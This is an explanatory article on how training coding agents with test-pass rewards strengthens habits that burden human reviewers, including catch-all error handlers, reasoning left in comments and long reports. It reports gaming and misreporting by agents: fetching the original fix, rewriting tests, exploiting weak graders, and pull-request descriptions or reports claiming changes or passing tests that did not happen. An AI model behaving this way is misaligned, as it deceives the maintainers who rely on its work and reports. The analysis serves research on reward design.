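# How rewarding coding agents for task success can strengthen habits that their human readers do not want

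## What is a coding agent rewarded for, and what does its reader need?

A coding agent is a language model that works on a codebase over many steps, reading files, editing them and running commands. Programmers use coding agents to fix bugs, add features and restructure old code, and someone usually has to read the result. Developers train these agents partly by reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts a task several times, a program scores each attempt, and training makes the choices in high-scoring attempts more likely. For software tasks, the score most often comes from a test suite, a set of small programs that run the code and check how it behaves.

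People often complain that coding agents produce work that passes the tests but is tedious to read. The code handles errors that cannot occur, the comments run long, and the final report leaves out what the user wanted to know. One explanation is that training on test results strengthens every habit that makes passing more likely, including habits that make the work worse for its reader. A habit here is any recurring feature of an agent's behaviour or style. Testing this explanation requires knowing exactly what the training score measures.

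### One bug fix, from prompt to reward

Suppose a user reports that the function that loads an open-source library's settings crashes when the settings file is empty. A maintainer fixes the function, adds a test that loads an empty file, and merges both changes. *The Verification Horizon* (Qwen Team, 2026) describes the team's pipeline for turning merged changes like this one into training tasks. The pipeline splits the change into a fix patch and a test patch (a patch is a file listing the lines to add and remove), restores the repository to its state before the fix, and packs it into an isolated container with a script that returns pass or fail. The script must fail on the buggy code with the new tests added, and pass once the fix is also applied. Otherwise the task goes back for repair.

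The format goes back to *SWE-bench* (Jimenez, Yang and colleagues, 2023), a benchmark of 2,294 such problems from 12 Python projects. On average, the bug report had 195 words, the codebase 438,000 lines, and the human fix 33 lines, so most of the difficulty lies in finding the place to edit.

The agent receives the bug report and the codebase, but not the maintainer's fix or the new tests. The software around the model, called the harness, supplies the tools, the instructions and the working environment. The *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026), from the code-editor company Cursor, describes a scheme in which the model makes one or more tool calls in each action, then chooses its next action based on the prompt and everything the tools have returned so far. For this bug, the agent might search for the loading function, reproduce the crash with a three-line script, edit the function, run the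 project's existing tests and stop with a short report. The whole attempt, from the prompt to the final state of the code, is called a rollout.

The verifier, the program that computes the reward, then applies the patch and runs the hidden tests. Some of them failed before the fix and should now pass. They check the requested change. The others passed all along and check that the patch has broken nothing. Xu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *CodeLift*, write the standard reward as a product:

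$$R = o_1 \times o_2 \times \dots \times o_m$$

where $o_t$ is 1 if the final code passes test $t$ and 0 if it fails. A single failed test makes the whole product zero. This is an outcome reward, a score for the end result of a rollout whatever the steps that led to it. The survey *Knowledge-Centric Automated Issue Resolution* (2026) gives the same rule for success on SWE-bench: the patch applies and the associated tests pass.

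Training collapsed when Xu and colleagues rewarded agents for the raw fraction of tests passed, the obvious alternative to an all-or-nothing reward. In most of their training tasks, the tests that already passed far outnumbered the tests for the requested change. An agent could therefore collect most of the reward by changing nothing, and the penalty for breaking something could outweigh the gain from a partial fix.

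Outcome rewards can be computed without running tests. *SWE-RL* (Wei, Duchenne and colleagues, 2025) scored each patch from 0 to 1 by its textual similarity to the human fix, and gave malformed answers −1. This avoided having to build and run thousands of repositories. The score depends on how the patch reads, since a needless comment makes it less similar to the human fix. But a correct patch also scores lower if the maintainer wrote the fix differently.

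When tests determine the reward, the entire rollout gets a single score of 0 or 1. Wu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) point out in *Beyond Binary Verifiable Rewards* that an attempt that found the faulty code and nearly repaired it scores 0, the same as one that made no progress. Successful attempts also all get the same score, as Shum, Hui and colleagues (2025) note in *SWE-RM*. For the settings bug, one rollout might add a two-line check for an empty file. Another might wrap the whole function in a handler that catches every error and returns the default settings. Unless a test loads a corrupt file and expects an error, both score 1. The maintainer would send the second patch back, because a user with a typo in the settings file would now get the defaults and no warning.

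### What each stage of training scores

Reinforcement learning on tasks usually comes late in training, after stages that score quite different things. *The Landscape of Agentic Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (Zhang, Geng and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual order.

Pretraining first teaches the model to predict text from a huge fixed corpus, and the score is the probability it gives to the words that actually follow. Good and bad comments in the corpus count alike. Supervised fine-tuning then scores the model in much the same way on a smaller set of example answers, so it scores well by resembling them. If the people who wrote those examples wrote terse pull requests, the model scores better when it is terse too.

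In preference training, people or another model judge which of two outputs is better, and the language model learns to produce the kind of output they prefer. When people do the judging, this is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Readability can directly affect the judgments, because the judges read what they rate. But Zhang and colleagues describe the classic form as a single-step problem, with one prompt, one response and one score. Judges in that setup don't read a forty-step rollout and the patch at the end of it.

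The next stage is reinforcement learning on whole tasks, where the environment provides the score, mainly when the task is complete. The survey *From Code Foundation Models to Agents and Applications* (2025) calls this signal sparse but unambiguous, because it is tied directly to success or failure. The training methods are mostly policy-gradient methods, which make the choices in well-rewarded rollouts more likely and those in other rollouts less likely.

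Developers train coding agents in different ways. Cursor started from an existing model, Kimi K2.5, trained it further on text that was mostly code, added a short phase of supervised fine-tuning and then ran large-scale reinforcement learning. A habit in the finished agent could therefore come from any of several stages.

### What the reader has to work with

When the agent stops, a person typically has four things to read: the changed code, the comments in it, the commit message or pull-request description, and the agent's final report. (A pull request is a proposal to merge a change into a project, which a reviewer accepts, rejects or sends back.) Each of the four serves a different purpose, and the test suite checks only part of what the code is for and none of the rest.

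| What the person reads | What the person needs from it | Direct effect on the test result |
|---|---|---|
| Changed code | Correct behaviour, also in cases without tests; code that is easy to check now and to alter later | Yes, for behaviour that some test exercises |
| Comments | Reasons that the code itself cannot show | None in ordinary code |
| Commit message or pull-request description | The purpose and scope of the change, and a record for whoever looks it up later | None |
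| Final report | What the agent did, what it checked and what it left open | None |

The last column uses the word "direct" because a note that the agent writes partway through a rollout can affect what it does afterwards, and so change the final code.

There is some evidence on what reviewers want from pull-request descriptions. Pirouzkhah, Wurzel Gonçalves and Bacchelli (2026), in *The Value of Effective Pull Request Description*, drew eight recommended elements from practitioners' guidelines, checked 80,000 pull requests for them and surveyed 64 developers. The developers most valued a statement of purpose and an explanation of the code, because these preserve the rationale and history of a change. But the best predictor of acceptance was a sentence saying what kind of feedback the contributor wanted. The pull requests come from an archive that ends in 2019, so they reflect what people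 needed from other people. An agent's reviewer plausibly needs more from the description, since there may be no colleague to ask about the change.

Coding agents describe their code changes in quite different styles. *How AI Coding Agents Communicate* (2026) compared five products and found that OpenAI Codex often uses headers and lists, while Claude Code writes at length and adds emojis. *Code Change Characteristics and Description Alignment* (2026) recommends that builders train agents to reason over the full set of changes, instead of stringing commit messages together, so that the description conveys intent, scope and rationale.

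Coding agents sometimes describe their changes incorrectly. In *Analyzing Message-Code Inconsistency in AI Coding Agent-Authored Pull Requests*, Gong, Pinna and colleagues (2026) examined 23,247 pull requests by five agents and flagged 1.7% as having descriptions strongly inconsistent with their code. Among the 432 partly or wholly mismatched cases that they sorted by hand, the most common fault (45.4%) was a description claiming changes that the code did not contain. The 1.7% figure is rough because, on a hand-labelled sample, their detector caught only 55% of the misaligned descriptions, and about a quarter of the descriptions it flagged were false positives. Reviewers accepted 28.3% of the flagged pull requests, compared with 80.0% of the others.

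A reward that consists of test results measures none of this. *FrogNano* (2026) describes the training of a small coding agent and includes a detector for cheating. One of the detector's categories covers final responses that claim the tests pass when the visible record contains no passing run. The detector logs these claims only for reporting and does not count them towards a verdict of cheating. The claims could not change a test score either, because the tests run on the code, not on the agent's report.

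### The proxy gap, and three kinds of habit

The proxy gap is the difference between what the verifier scores and what the people who use the work want. The Qwen Team argue that every verifier is only a proxy for human intent, partly because people cannot state their intent in full until a counterexample shows them what they left out. They also claim that training widens the gap, because the model learns to exploit cases where the score and the intent differ. *Reward Engineering for Software Tasks* (Masud, Wasi and colleagues, 2026) surveys more than 50 papers and attributes the problem to competing goals, since correctness, security, efficiency and readability are hard to reduce to one number. For bug fixing, it still recommends test execution as the primary reward wherever tests exist. Test execution is the most faithful signal available, but it does not measure readability.

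Reward hacking is a narrower term that means obtaining reward by exploiting a flaw in the verifier or the environment instead of doing the intended task. *Multi-step SWE* (2026) gives an example from a task in which agents build an interpreter for the Lua programming language. If the verifier checked only that every test program runs to completion, an interpreter whose "assert" command never fails would pass. The verifier therefore includes programs that must stop with an error.

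A weak test can also let a wrong patch through without any such exploit. The Qwen Team distinguish these ordinary false positives from reward hacking, in which the agent actively uses a leak, for instance by fetching the original fix from the internet. They reviewed rollouts by their own model Qwen-Turbo and found that 4.32% retrieved some artefact of the solution. Those rollouts passed 72.34% of the time, against 59.99% for all rollouts. This is a correlation, but it shows the kind of advantage that training could reinforce.

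In the settings bug example, an agent that reruns the tests after every edit is more likely to pass, and the maintainer benefits too. An agent that looks up the merged fix, or rewrites the failing test, is cheating. The agent that added the catch-all error handler did not cheat. It did its own work, and its patch passed tests that ran as their writer intended. But the maintainer still has to notice the handler, work out what it hides and ask for its removal. A monitor that looks for stolen fixes and altered tests would not flag the handler. This account is mainly about habits of this kind.

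### Four premises

Put as an argument, the account needs four things to be true.

1. The reward depends only on the outcome. Comments, descriptions and reports leave it unchanged, and so does any property of the code that no test exercises. Published reward functions can settle this for the agents whose developers disclose them.
2. Training strengthens whatever raises the reward, style included. A comparison of the same model before and after training on test results bears on this one, ideally with a second copy that trained on a different reward.
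3. Some of the habits that training strengthens cost the reader time, or lead the reader to a wrong conclusion. The people who review and maintain the code are the ones to ask.
4. Nothing else in training offsets those habits. Preference training could do so, and so could a penalty for bad style.

"Outcome only" is an idealisation, since laboratories often combine the outcome reward with others. Cursor scores Composer 2's rollouts for succinctness and sound engineering as well as correctness, and adds rewards for coding style and communication, on the grounds that developers also care about readability, speed, cost and how the agent behaves during a session. But an added reward does not necessarily help the reader. Wu and colleagues have the model compare its own rollouts and give a small bonus for better debugging, but in their main configuration only failed rollouts can receive it, so a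 tidy patch and an untidy one both score exactly 1 if they pass.

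## How does a reward for passing tests change habits that the tests never check?

Training uses a rollout's score to adjust the probability of everything the agent wrote during it, so it can change how tidy the agent's patches are even though the tests don't measure tidiness. We can work out from the update rule which habits become more common, and roughly how fast.

### One score for every token

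A language model writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Its history $h_t$ at each point contains the bug report, the files it has opened, the output of its commands and everything it has written so far. From this history, it computes a probability $\pi_\theta(a_t \mid h_t)$ for each possible next token $a_t$, where $\theta$ is the model's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts.

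The aim of training is to raise the expected reward, $J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}[R(\tau)]$, where $\tau$ is a rollout and $R$ its score. A test suite has no slope to follow, since its result jumps from 0 to 1. Policy-gradient methods get round this by taking the slope of the probabilities instead:

$$\nabla_\theta J = \mathbb{E}\Big[ R(\tau) \sum_t \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid h_t) \Big]$$

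The training algorithm runs the agent, scores the result, and calculates for each token the parameter change that would have made that token more likely at that point. It then multiplies these changes by the score, adds them up, and moves the parameters a small step in the direction of the sum.

With raw scores of 0 and 1, failed rollouts would have no effect at all. Developers therefore subtract a baseline first. This gives poor rollouts a negative weight and makes the estimate less noisy, without changing the direction of the expected gradient. The difference between score and baseline is the advantage. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced for mathematics problems, gets its baseline by running the same task several times. If the $G$ rollouts in a group earn rewards $r_1, \dots, r_G$, the advantage of rollout $i$ is

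$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \bar{r}}{\sigma_r}$$

where $\bar{r}$ is the average reward in the group and $\sigma_r$ the standard deviation.

The older approach trained a second model, about as large as the first, to estimate the baseline. GRPO needs only extra samples, and *DeepSeekMath* drew 64 per question. Dividing by the standard deviation is optional, and the calculations below leave it out until its effects are discussed.

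GRPO then applies the same $A_i$ to every token in the rollout. Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) state in a formal remark in *Exploration vs Exploitation* that a token's advantage does not depend on its position. In the settings-file bug, the tokens that repair the condition get the same weight as those in the comment above them and in the closing sentence of the final report. *Rethinking the Role of Entropy in Optimizing Tool-Use Behaviors* (2026) uses the same uniform assignment for agents that call tools and describes the resulting signal as stable but coarse.

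On long tasks, Cursor's Composer 2 summarises its progress and continues from the summary. Cursor applies the final reward to every token the model produced along the way, including the summaries. Summaries that lose critical information tend to lead to failure, so they become less likely.

### Eight attempts at one bug

Suppose the agent tries to fix the settings bug eight times. In four attempts it wraps the loading function in a handler that catches every error, and three of these pass. In the other four it writes no such handler, and one passes. The mean reward is 0.5, so each pass has an advantage of +0.5 and each failure has an advantage of −0.5.

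| | Passes (+0.5 each) | Failures (−0.5 each) | Summed advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| With the handler | 3 | 1 | +1 |
| Without it | 1 | 3 | −1 |

If all eight rollouts reached the choice from the same point, the update makes the handler more likely, even though one clean patch passed and one patch with the handler failed.

### How a small advantage adds up

Few habits separate passes from failures as sharply as that. To see what a weak one does, let $p$ be the probability that a rollout shows the habit, $q_1$ the success rate with it and $q_0$ the success rate without it, other things being equal. The expected reward is

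$$J = p\,q_1 + (1-p)\,q_0$$

Training does not move $p$ directly. A convenient stand-in for the parameter that it moves is the log-odds, $t = \ln\frac{p}{1-p}$, which is 0 when the habit appears half the time and grows without limit as $p$ approaches 1. Since $dp/dt = p(1-p)$, the gradient is

$$\frac{dJ}{dt} = p(1-p)(q_1 - q_0)$$

Suppose $q_1 = 0.55$, $q_0 = 0.50$, and the habit initially appears in one rollout out of ten. The first step of size 1 adds 0.0045 to $t$, which raises $p$ from 0.1 to about 0.1004. Nobody reading the agent's output would notice this change. But every step raises $p$, and after about 530 steps the habit appears in nine rollouts out of ten.

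The factor $p(1-p)$ makes growth slow at both ends. With the same five-point advantage, going from 1% to 10% takes about 1,900 steps, going from 10% to 50% about 265, and going from 50% to 90% another 265. A habit that the starting model shows occasionally therefore becomes common much sooner than one it almost never shows. *The Debate on RLVR Reasoning Capability Boundary* (2025) simulates a similar case with a handful of possible actions. The probabilities of initially likely actions rose first, even when a rarer action was better, and levelled off as they approached 1. With longer training, the better but rarer action can become more likely later. In a coding agent, a clumsy way to pass can therefore become common before the model has often tried a neat one. Once both pass equally often, the outcome reward no longer favours switching.

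*Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies* (2026) derives a more general version of this formula, for a mixture of any number of alternatives, where alternative $i$ has weight $w_i$ and reward $r_i$. The gradient on alternative $i$'s score is $w_i(r_i - \bar{R})$, where $\bar{R}$ is the average reward over the mixture. An alternative's score therefore rises if its reward is above the current average.

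The direction of growth is much safer to predict than its speed. The figure of 530 steps is only an illustration, because it assumes exact gradients and a step size of 1, and it depends on how one measures a step. Natural gradient ascent, which scales each step by its effect on the probabilities, adds a constant 0.05 to $t$ each time and needs only 88 steps. Cursor trains with Adam, another optimiser, which rescales the step for each parameter separately.

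The formula has no term for the habit's effect on the reader. The gradient is $p(1-p)(q_1-q_0)$ whether each handler takes up ten minutes of the maintainer's time or ten hours. Subtracting a penalty $c$ from the reward whenever the habit appears would change the gradient to $p(1-p)(q_1-q_0-c)$, and any $c$ above 0.05 would make the habit less frequent. Someone has to add that penalty to the reward, as Cursor does for length.

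### Correlation is not enough

A common shorthand for all this is that training strengthens whatever correlates with success. Taken literally, that is wrong for the expected gradient. Let $Q(h,a)$ be the chance that the rollout eventually passes if the model chooses token $a$ after history $h$, and let $V(h)$ be the chance of passing from $h$, averaged over all the tokens that the model might choose. The expected push on $a$ is proportional to

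$$\pi(a \mid h)\,\big(Q(h,a) - V(h)\big)$$

Anything that happened before the choice is part of $h$. It raises or lowers the chance of success equally for every alternative, and since the probabilities of the alternatives must add up to 1, an equal push on all of them cancels out. Only the choice's own effect on later success remains. Chen and colleagues define a token's advantage in the same conditional way, from the rollouts in which that token follows that history.

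A numerical example shows how complete the cancellation is. Suppose half of the rollouts find the real cause of the settings bug, and those pass 90% of the time while the others pass 10%. After its last edit to the code's logic, the agent adds a long comment in 80% of the rollouts that found the cause, because there is something to explain, and in 20% of the rest. Across all rollouts, those with a long comment pass 74% of the time and those without one pass 26%, even though the comment has no effect on any test. This is almost exactly the pattern in the group of eight.

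Among 100 rollouts that found the cause, the average advantage is +0.4 with or without the comment. The slope of a choice's log-probability with respect to its log-odds is one minus its probability. Writing the comment has probability 0.8, so its slope is 0.2, and omitting it has a slope of 0.8. Before multiplying by the advantage, the 80 rollouts with the comment each contribute 0.2 towards raising its log-odds, for a total of 16. The 20 without it each contribute 0.8 towards lowering them, which is also 16. The contributions from rollouts that missed the cause cancel in the same way, with the signs reversed. The expected update to the comment's log-odds is therefore zero, despite a 48-point difference in success rates.

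The success rates $q_1$ and $q_0$ in the growth formula must therefore be causal, meaning that they compare success with and without the habit from the same starting point. A tally of passes and failures, such as the one for the eight attempts, cannot by itself establish the habit's effect on success.

A comment that the agent writes halfway through a rollout can affect the test result through the agent's own later behaviour. It stays in the history for every later step and may help the agent avoid breaking the line it explains. The reward can therefore push the agent directly towards writing such comments. The agent writes the final report after its last edit, when nothing it does can change the test result, so under a pure outcome reward the expected direct push on the report's wording is exactly zero. If reports get worse during such training, the cause must be something other than their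 own effect on the tests.

Four habits in the settings example stand in quite different relations to the reward:

| Habit | Effect on passing, other things equal | Direct push from the outcome reward |
|---|---|---|
| Rerunning the tests after each edit | Raises it, by catching mistakes | Upwards, and the reader benefits |
| Catching every error, when no test loads a corrupt file | May raise it, though the code is worse | Upwards if it does, and the reader pays |
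| A long comment after a correct diagnosis | None, though the two occur together | None |
| Bullet points instead of paragraphs in the final report | None | None |

### How habits grow without helping

The cancellation holds on average over infinitely many rollouts from a model that can adjust each choice separately. But real training uses small samples, and the same parameters determine all the model's choices.

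Luck alone produces lopsided groups quite often. Suppose the handler makes no difference, four of the eight attempts have it, and four of the eight pass. At least three of the four passing attempts will then have the handler in 17 of the 70 possible arrangements, or 24% of the time. The next group may be lopsided the other way, so chance makes a habit more or less common at random, without favouring growth. But an agent has many habits, and some will change a lot. Larger groups reduce this problem. *SocialRL* (2026) proves that GRPO's systematic error from using a finite group of $G$ attempts shrinks in proportion to $1/G$, and that with very large groups the method recovers the true policy gradient up to a scale factor.

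Shared parameters can give a useless habit a consistent direction. Huang, Xu and Li (2026), in *All Work And No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy*, work out how an update on one rollout affects another. Let $U_i$ be the gradient of the log-probability of rollout $i$. A step with learning rate $\eta$ that reinforces rollout $j$ changes the parameters by $\eta A_j U_j$, and to a first approximation it changes the log-probability of rollout $i$ by

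$$\Delta \log \pi_\theta(\tau_i) \approx \eta A_j\, U_i^{\top} U_j$$

Reinforcing one rollout makes another more likely if their gradients point in similar directions, and less likely if they point in opposite directions. Huang and colleagues measured this coupling, the inner product of the two gradients, for pairs of correct solutions that a 7-billion-parameter model gave to mathematics problems. Coupling was much more strongly positive between solutions that used the same method than between solutions that used different methods, where it was weak or negative.

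The same arithmetic applies to parts of a rollout. Suppose the parameters that make the agent better at diagnosing a bug also make it more inclined to write long comments, perhaps because careful diagnosis and long comments occurred together in its earlier training data. Training strengthens the diagnosis because it causes passes, and this also strengthens the habit of writing long comments, which the reward does not penalize. How strong such couplings are in a real coding agent is an empirical question that the mathematics experiment does not answer.

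Rewarding one habit can also strengthen others that usually accompany it, as Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) found in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*. They trained two small models on long sums of decimals, using a deliberately broken verifier. In one run, it also accepted any answer containing the word "python". The models took up the whole style that usually surrounds the word, writing Python-like code followed by an invented output, although they could have just added the word to an otherwise normal solution. For the sum 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756, one such answer presented −33.054 as the program's result, but the correct total is 79.637.

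### When nothing in the reward points either way

A habit can drift during training if it doesn't affect whether the tests pass and isn't tied to a habit that does. The standard GRPO update slightly biases this drift toward tokens that are already common, because of a rule called clipping. Developers often take several update steps on the same batch of rollouts. To keep the model from moving too far on old data, clipping stops the updates from raising a token's probability further once it exceeds $1+\varepsilon$ times its old value. With $\varepsilon = 0.2$, a token at 0.6 can rise to 0.72 before the limit takes effect, but a token at 0.01 can rise only to 0.012.

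The cleanest test of such drift is to train on rewards that carry no information. Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) did this with Qwen2.5-Math-7B in *Spurious Rewards*. Random rewards raised the model's score on a mathematics benchmark by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 for true rewards. The model often reasons in code that it never runs, and the frequency of this habit rose from 65% to over 90% under uninformative rewards. *Spurious Rewards* attributes the increase to clipping, which amplifies behaviour that was already likely after pretraining.

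Researchers disagree about how general this is. Shao and colleagues often saw no gains in other model families, such as Llama 3 and OLMo 2. Chen and colleagues report gains in Llama and QwQ models, but argue that clipping does not cause them. In their analysis, clipping supplies no useful learning signal but makes the model's output more predictable by concentrating probability on fewer choices. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) attributes the outcome to the starting model and the information in the prompts, because random-reward training on meaningless tokens gave very different results depending on whether a mathematics instruction preceded them. The safest conclusion about habits is that a style can become more uniform during reinforcement learning even if nothing in the reward favours it, and that which style becomes dominant depends on the starting model. The size of the effect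 also depends on training settings. For example, *DeepSeekMath* took only one update step per batch, and clipping has no effect in that case.

### When the verifier is wrong

The success rates in the growth formula are rates of passing the verifier. When the verifier makes mistakes, they differ from the rates of correct work, and the effect on habits depends on the kind of mistake. Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, review 58 studies of this problem and separate random errors from systematic ones. Random errors strike good and bad answers without regard to what is in them. Say that a verifier passes wrong work at rate $\rho^+$ and fails correct work at rate $\rho^-$. Subtracting the group mean removes the constant part of the error, and every difference in expected reward shrinks by the factor

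$$J_v = 1 - \rho^+ - \rho^-$$

With 10% false passes and 20% false failures, $J_v$ is 0.7. The five-point advantage in the earlier example becomes 3.5 points, and the 530 steps become about 760. Growth slows but keeps its direction as long as $J_v$ is positive.

Systematic grading errors depend on some property of the answer, and a model can learn to produce that property. For example, if no test loads a corrupt file, the catch-all handler reliably helps a faulty patch pass. Egashira and colleagues found that the damage from a flaw planted in the grader depends on how often the model already produces the feature that triggers it and how much that feature improves the model's expected reward. When the grader accepted every answer containing "python", the share of correct answers fell from 85.6% to 0.6%. The word "Certainly" did less harm, with accuracy levelling off at 64.3%, because the models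 put it in front of mostly sound reasoning. The models did not adopt a trigger that worked only half the time. The grader's average error rate at the start of training was a poor guide to the damage, since a flaw that the model rarely triggers at first can still end in collapse.

The experimenters had designed the flaws in these arithmetic tasks to be found. Weak test suites do not always have such consequences. Gupta and Joshi cite one study in which leaky unit tests inflated the training reward by 8.37 points but left accuracy on held-out problems practically unchanged. They also cite an automated attacker that found a patch known to be wrong that still passed the tests on 28.5% of a sample of tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a screened subset of SWE-bench. Software tasks therefore have exploitable flaws too, but whether an agent finds them during ordinary training depends on what it already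 tends to write.

### Two distortions from normalisation

So far the advantage has been the reward minus the group mean. Standard GRPO transforms it twice more, and both transformations can affect habits in ways unrelated to the tests.

One mechanism is the way GRPO scales advantages. It divides each reward's difference from the group mean by the group's standard deviation, which can make a trivial difference in style or length count as much as a failed test. If four rollouts get rewards of 1, 1, 1 and 0, the mean is 0.75 and the standard deviation is 0.433, so each pass gets an advantage of +0.58 and the failure gets −1.73. If all four pass but one loses 0.01 for a minor fault, the differences from the mean are a hundred times smaller, but so is the standard deviation, and the advantages are again +0.58 and −1.73. *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* (2026) points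 out that in groups of two, the division preserves only the sign of the difference between the two rewards.

Cursor says it dropped the division in Composer 2 because it massively overweights small differences in behaviour when every rollout is equally correct. Composer 2 earns extra rewards for things like coding style, so equally correct rollouts would often receive different rewards. If a small difference came from a good measure of readability, magnifying it would favour readable code, but the division magnifies accidental differences just as much as meaningful ones.

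With pure 0/1 rewards this problem cannot arise, because a group in which all rollouts pass has no differences to magnify, but dividing by the standard deviation still causes a milder one. For a group of $N$ rollouts with $k$ passes, *Concise Reasoning via Reinforcement Learning* (2025) gives the standard deviation as $\sqrt{\frac{k}{N}(1-\frac{k}{N})}$. With four passes out of eight that is 0.5, so the division doubles every advantage. With one pass or seven it is 0.33, so the division triples them. Tasks that the agent nearly always passes or nearly always fails therefore gain weight relative to the rest. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) gives the exact objective that GRPO maximises with large groups, which is $2\arcsin\sqrt{s}$ instead of the success rate $s$ on a task. The slope of this function is steepest when $s$ is near 0 or 1.

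Dividing by the group's standard deviation gives nearly decided tasks more relative weight, but contested tasks still count for more. Adding up the sizes of all eight advantages, a seven-to-one group has 44% of the weight of an evenly split group without the division, and 66% with it. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to this kind of training, puts the bias more strongly than these figures support, claiming that nearly decided tasks drown out the contested ones. The added weight does mean that a habit that occasionally saves an attempt at an easy task from failing, as a catch-all handler might, is reinforced somewhat more than its effect on the overall success rate would justify.

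The other transformation divides each rollout's contribution by its length. If a failure has an advantage of −0.5, each token gets −0.00025 when the rollout has 2,000 tokens, and a quarter of that when it has 8,000. Long failures therefore lose less probability per token than short ones, while short passes gain more per token than long ones. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) identified this length bias and the bias from the standard deviation. It also found the division by length in all five open-source implementations of PPO that it checked, although the formula for PPO, an older method, does not contain it.

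The proposed remedy, Dr. GRPO (for "GRPO Done Right"), removes both divisions and uses a constant in place of the length. In an experiment with a 1.5-billion-parameter model on mathematics problems, responses under standard GRPO kept getting longer after the reward had stopped improving much. Under Dr. GRPO they grew far less, and incorrect answers on the test sets were substantially shorter. Some of the wordiness that people attribute to reinforcement learning may therefore come from one term in the implementation, rather than from longer text helping the model to pass.

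*A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization* (2026) notes that Dr. GRPO reduces bias but makes gradients noisier. The choice between Dr. GRPO and the standard method does not always matter much. In a small comparison in *Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs* (2026), with a 1-billion-parameter model and 80 training steps, Dr. GRPO scored 0.529 and 0.544 in its two runs, against 0.526 for the standard method. Its average lead was smaller than the difference between its two runs. But that test measured accuracy over a very short period, and a bias in length could take longer to show. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024) lists another option, dividing by the total length of the whole group so that every token in the group has equal weight.

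Cursor followed Dr. GRPO in removing the length term, on the grounds that it introduces a length bias. If an agent trained this way is wordy, the wordiness needs another explanation, such as a real benefit from working at greater length or a style learned in an earlier stage of training.

### What a KL penalty restrains

Many training schemes include a force that pulls the model back towards its starting point. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far one probability distribution has moved from another, and a KL penalty subtracts a multiple of it from the objective:

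$$J_\beta(\theta) = \mathbb{E}[R(\tau)] - \beta\, \text{KL}(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}})$$

Here $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is a reference model, usually the model as it was before reinforcement learning, and $\beta$ sets the strength of the pull. For the single habit from before, with log-odds $t_{\text{ref}}$ in the reference model, the gradient becomes

$$p(1-p)\,\big[(q_1 - q_0) - \beta\,(t - t_{\text{ref}})\big]$$

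Growth now stops when $t = t_{\text{ref}} + (q_1-q_0)/\beta$. *Reshaping Reasoning in LLMs* (2025) analyses the choice between reasoning patterns using the same two terms, a pattern's success rate and $\beta$ times the logarithm of its probability relative to the reference.

Suppose again that the habit starts at 10% and raises the success rate by five percentage points. With a KL penalty of $\beta = 0.04$, the value in *DeepSeekMath*, the habit settles at about 28% instead of growing indefinitely. With $\beta = 0.01$, it reaches 94%. *DeepSeekMath* scales its rewards and averages over tokens, so the same $\beta$ would not have exactly these effects there. If the habit raises the success rate by fifty points, it becomes nearly universal even with $\beta = 0.04$. If it has no effect on success, the penalty returns it to its starting frequency. A KL penalty therefore works well against drift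 and weak pressure, but poorly against habits that help a lot.

Huang and colleagues prove a related result for whole strategies, which is that the optimal policy puts nearly all its probability on the best strategy once the reward gap between it and the second-best is large enough relative to $\beta$. They also argue that reinforcement learning without a KL penalty tends towards a single strategy, and in their experiments accuracy eventually collapsed even in runs with the penalty. But Cursor, which uses a KL penalty, reports that Composer 2 improved both its average result and its best result over several attempts, which would be surprising if the model had narrowed to one approach.

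Some developers leave out the penalty that keeps the model close to its starting point. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* explains why this seems safe for tasks with a rule-based verifier. In preference training, a learned reward model is accurate only for outputs like those it has seen, so the language model must stay close to them. A rule that checks the answer is equally accurate for any output. But this argument applies only to what the rule checks. Comments and reports can change in any way without affecting the score, and the penalty may have been the only restraint on them.

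The effect of the KL penalty depends on where the model started, because the penalty measures departure from the reference model in any direction. If the reference model already writes a comment above every line, the model is penalized for learning to leave those comments out but not for keeping them.

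## Which unwanted habits appear in the code that agents write?

Under the update rule, an unwanted habit may spread because it helps the agent pass, because it accompanies something else that helps, or by chance. Programmers complain about a few specific habits. For each one, we need to know whether it could raise the pass rate and how good the evidence is that training produced it.

### Reasoning left in comments

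The most direct evidence comes from Cursor, which watched for new behaviour while training Composer 2 with reinforcement learning. The model began to leave long chains of thought (the working that a model writes before it acts or answers) in code comments. The sample below shows what such a comment might look like for the settings-file bug. Like all the code samples in this section, it is an illustration, not real agent output.

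```python
# parse() crashes on "". Could fix parse() itself, but export.py
# also calls it... does it rely on the error? Yes, line 88. So check
# here instead. The old test passes None, so use "not text".
if not text:
    return DEFAULTS
```

The fix is fine, but the only fact worth keeping in the comment is that export.py relies on the error. A maintainer has to read through the agent's deliberation to find it, and the line number will be wrong once someone adds or removes code above that line in export.py.

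Comments like this can plausibly help an agent pass, since working through the options just above the code may lead to better code. The outcome reward would then strengthen the habit directly.

Another possible explanation is Composer 2's length penalty, which depends on a weighted sum that includes thinking tokens and tool-call tokens. A comment inside an edit is part of a tool call. If thinking tokens carried more weight, moving the reasoning into comments would reduce the penalty, and the habit would come from a reward that Cursor had added for the user's benefit. Cursor's observation is good evidence that the habit grew during reinforcement learning, but it is only half a sentence long and includes no frequencies or comparison run, so we can't tell from it which part of the reward was responsible.

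Cursor also saw the model collapse to using only the terminal, although it had separate tools for reading, editing and searching files. A shell command can do most of what those tools do:

```
sed -i '14s/if text:/if text is not None:/' settings/loader.py
```

An agent that edits files through shell commands can pass just as many tasks, and it has to learn only one interface instead of several. The resulting file is the same, so the person who reviews the finished patch isn't affected. But a user who follows the session has to decipher the commands to see what the agent is changing.

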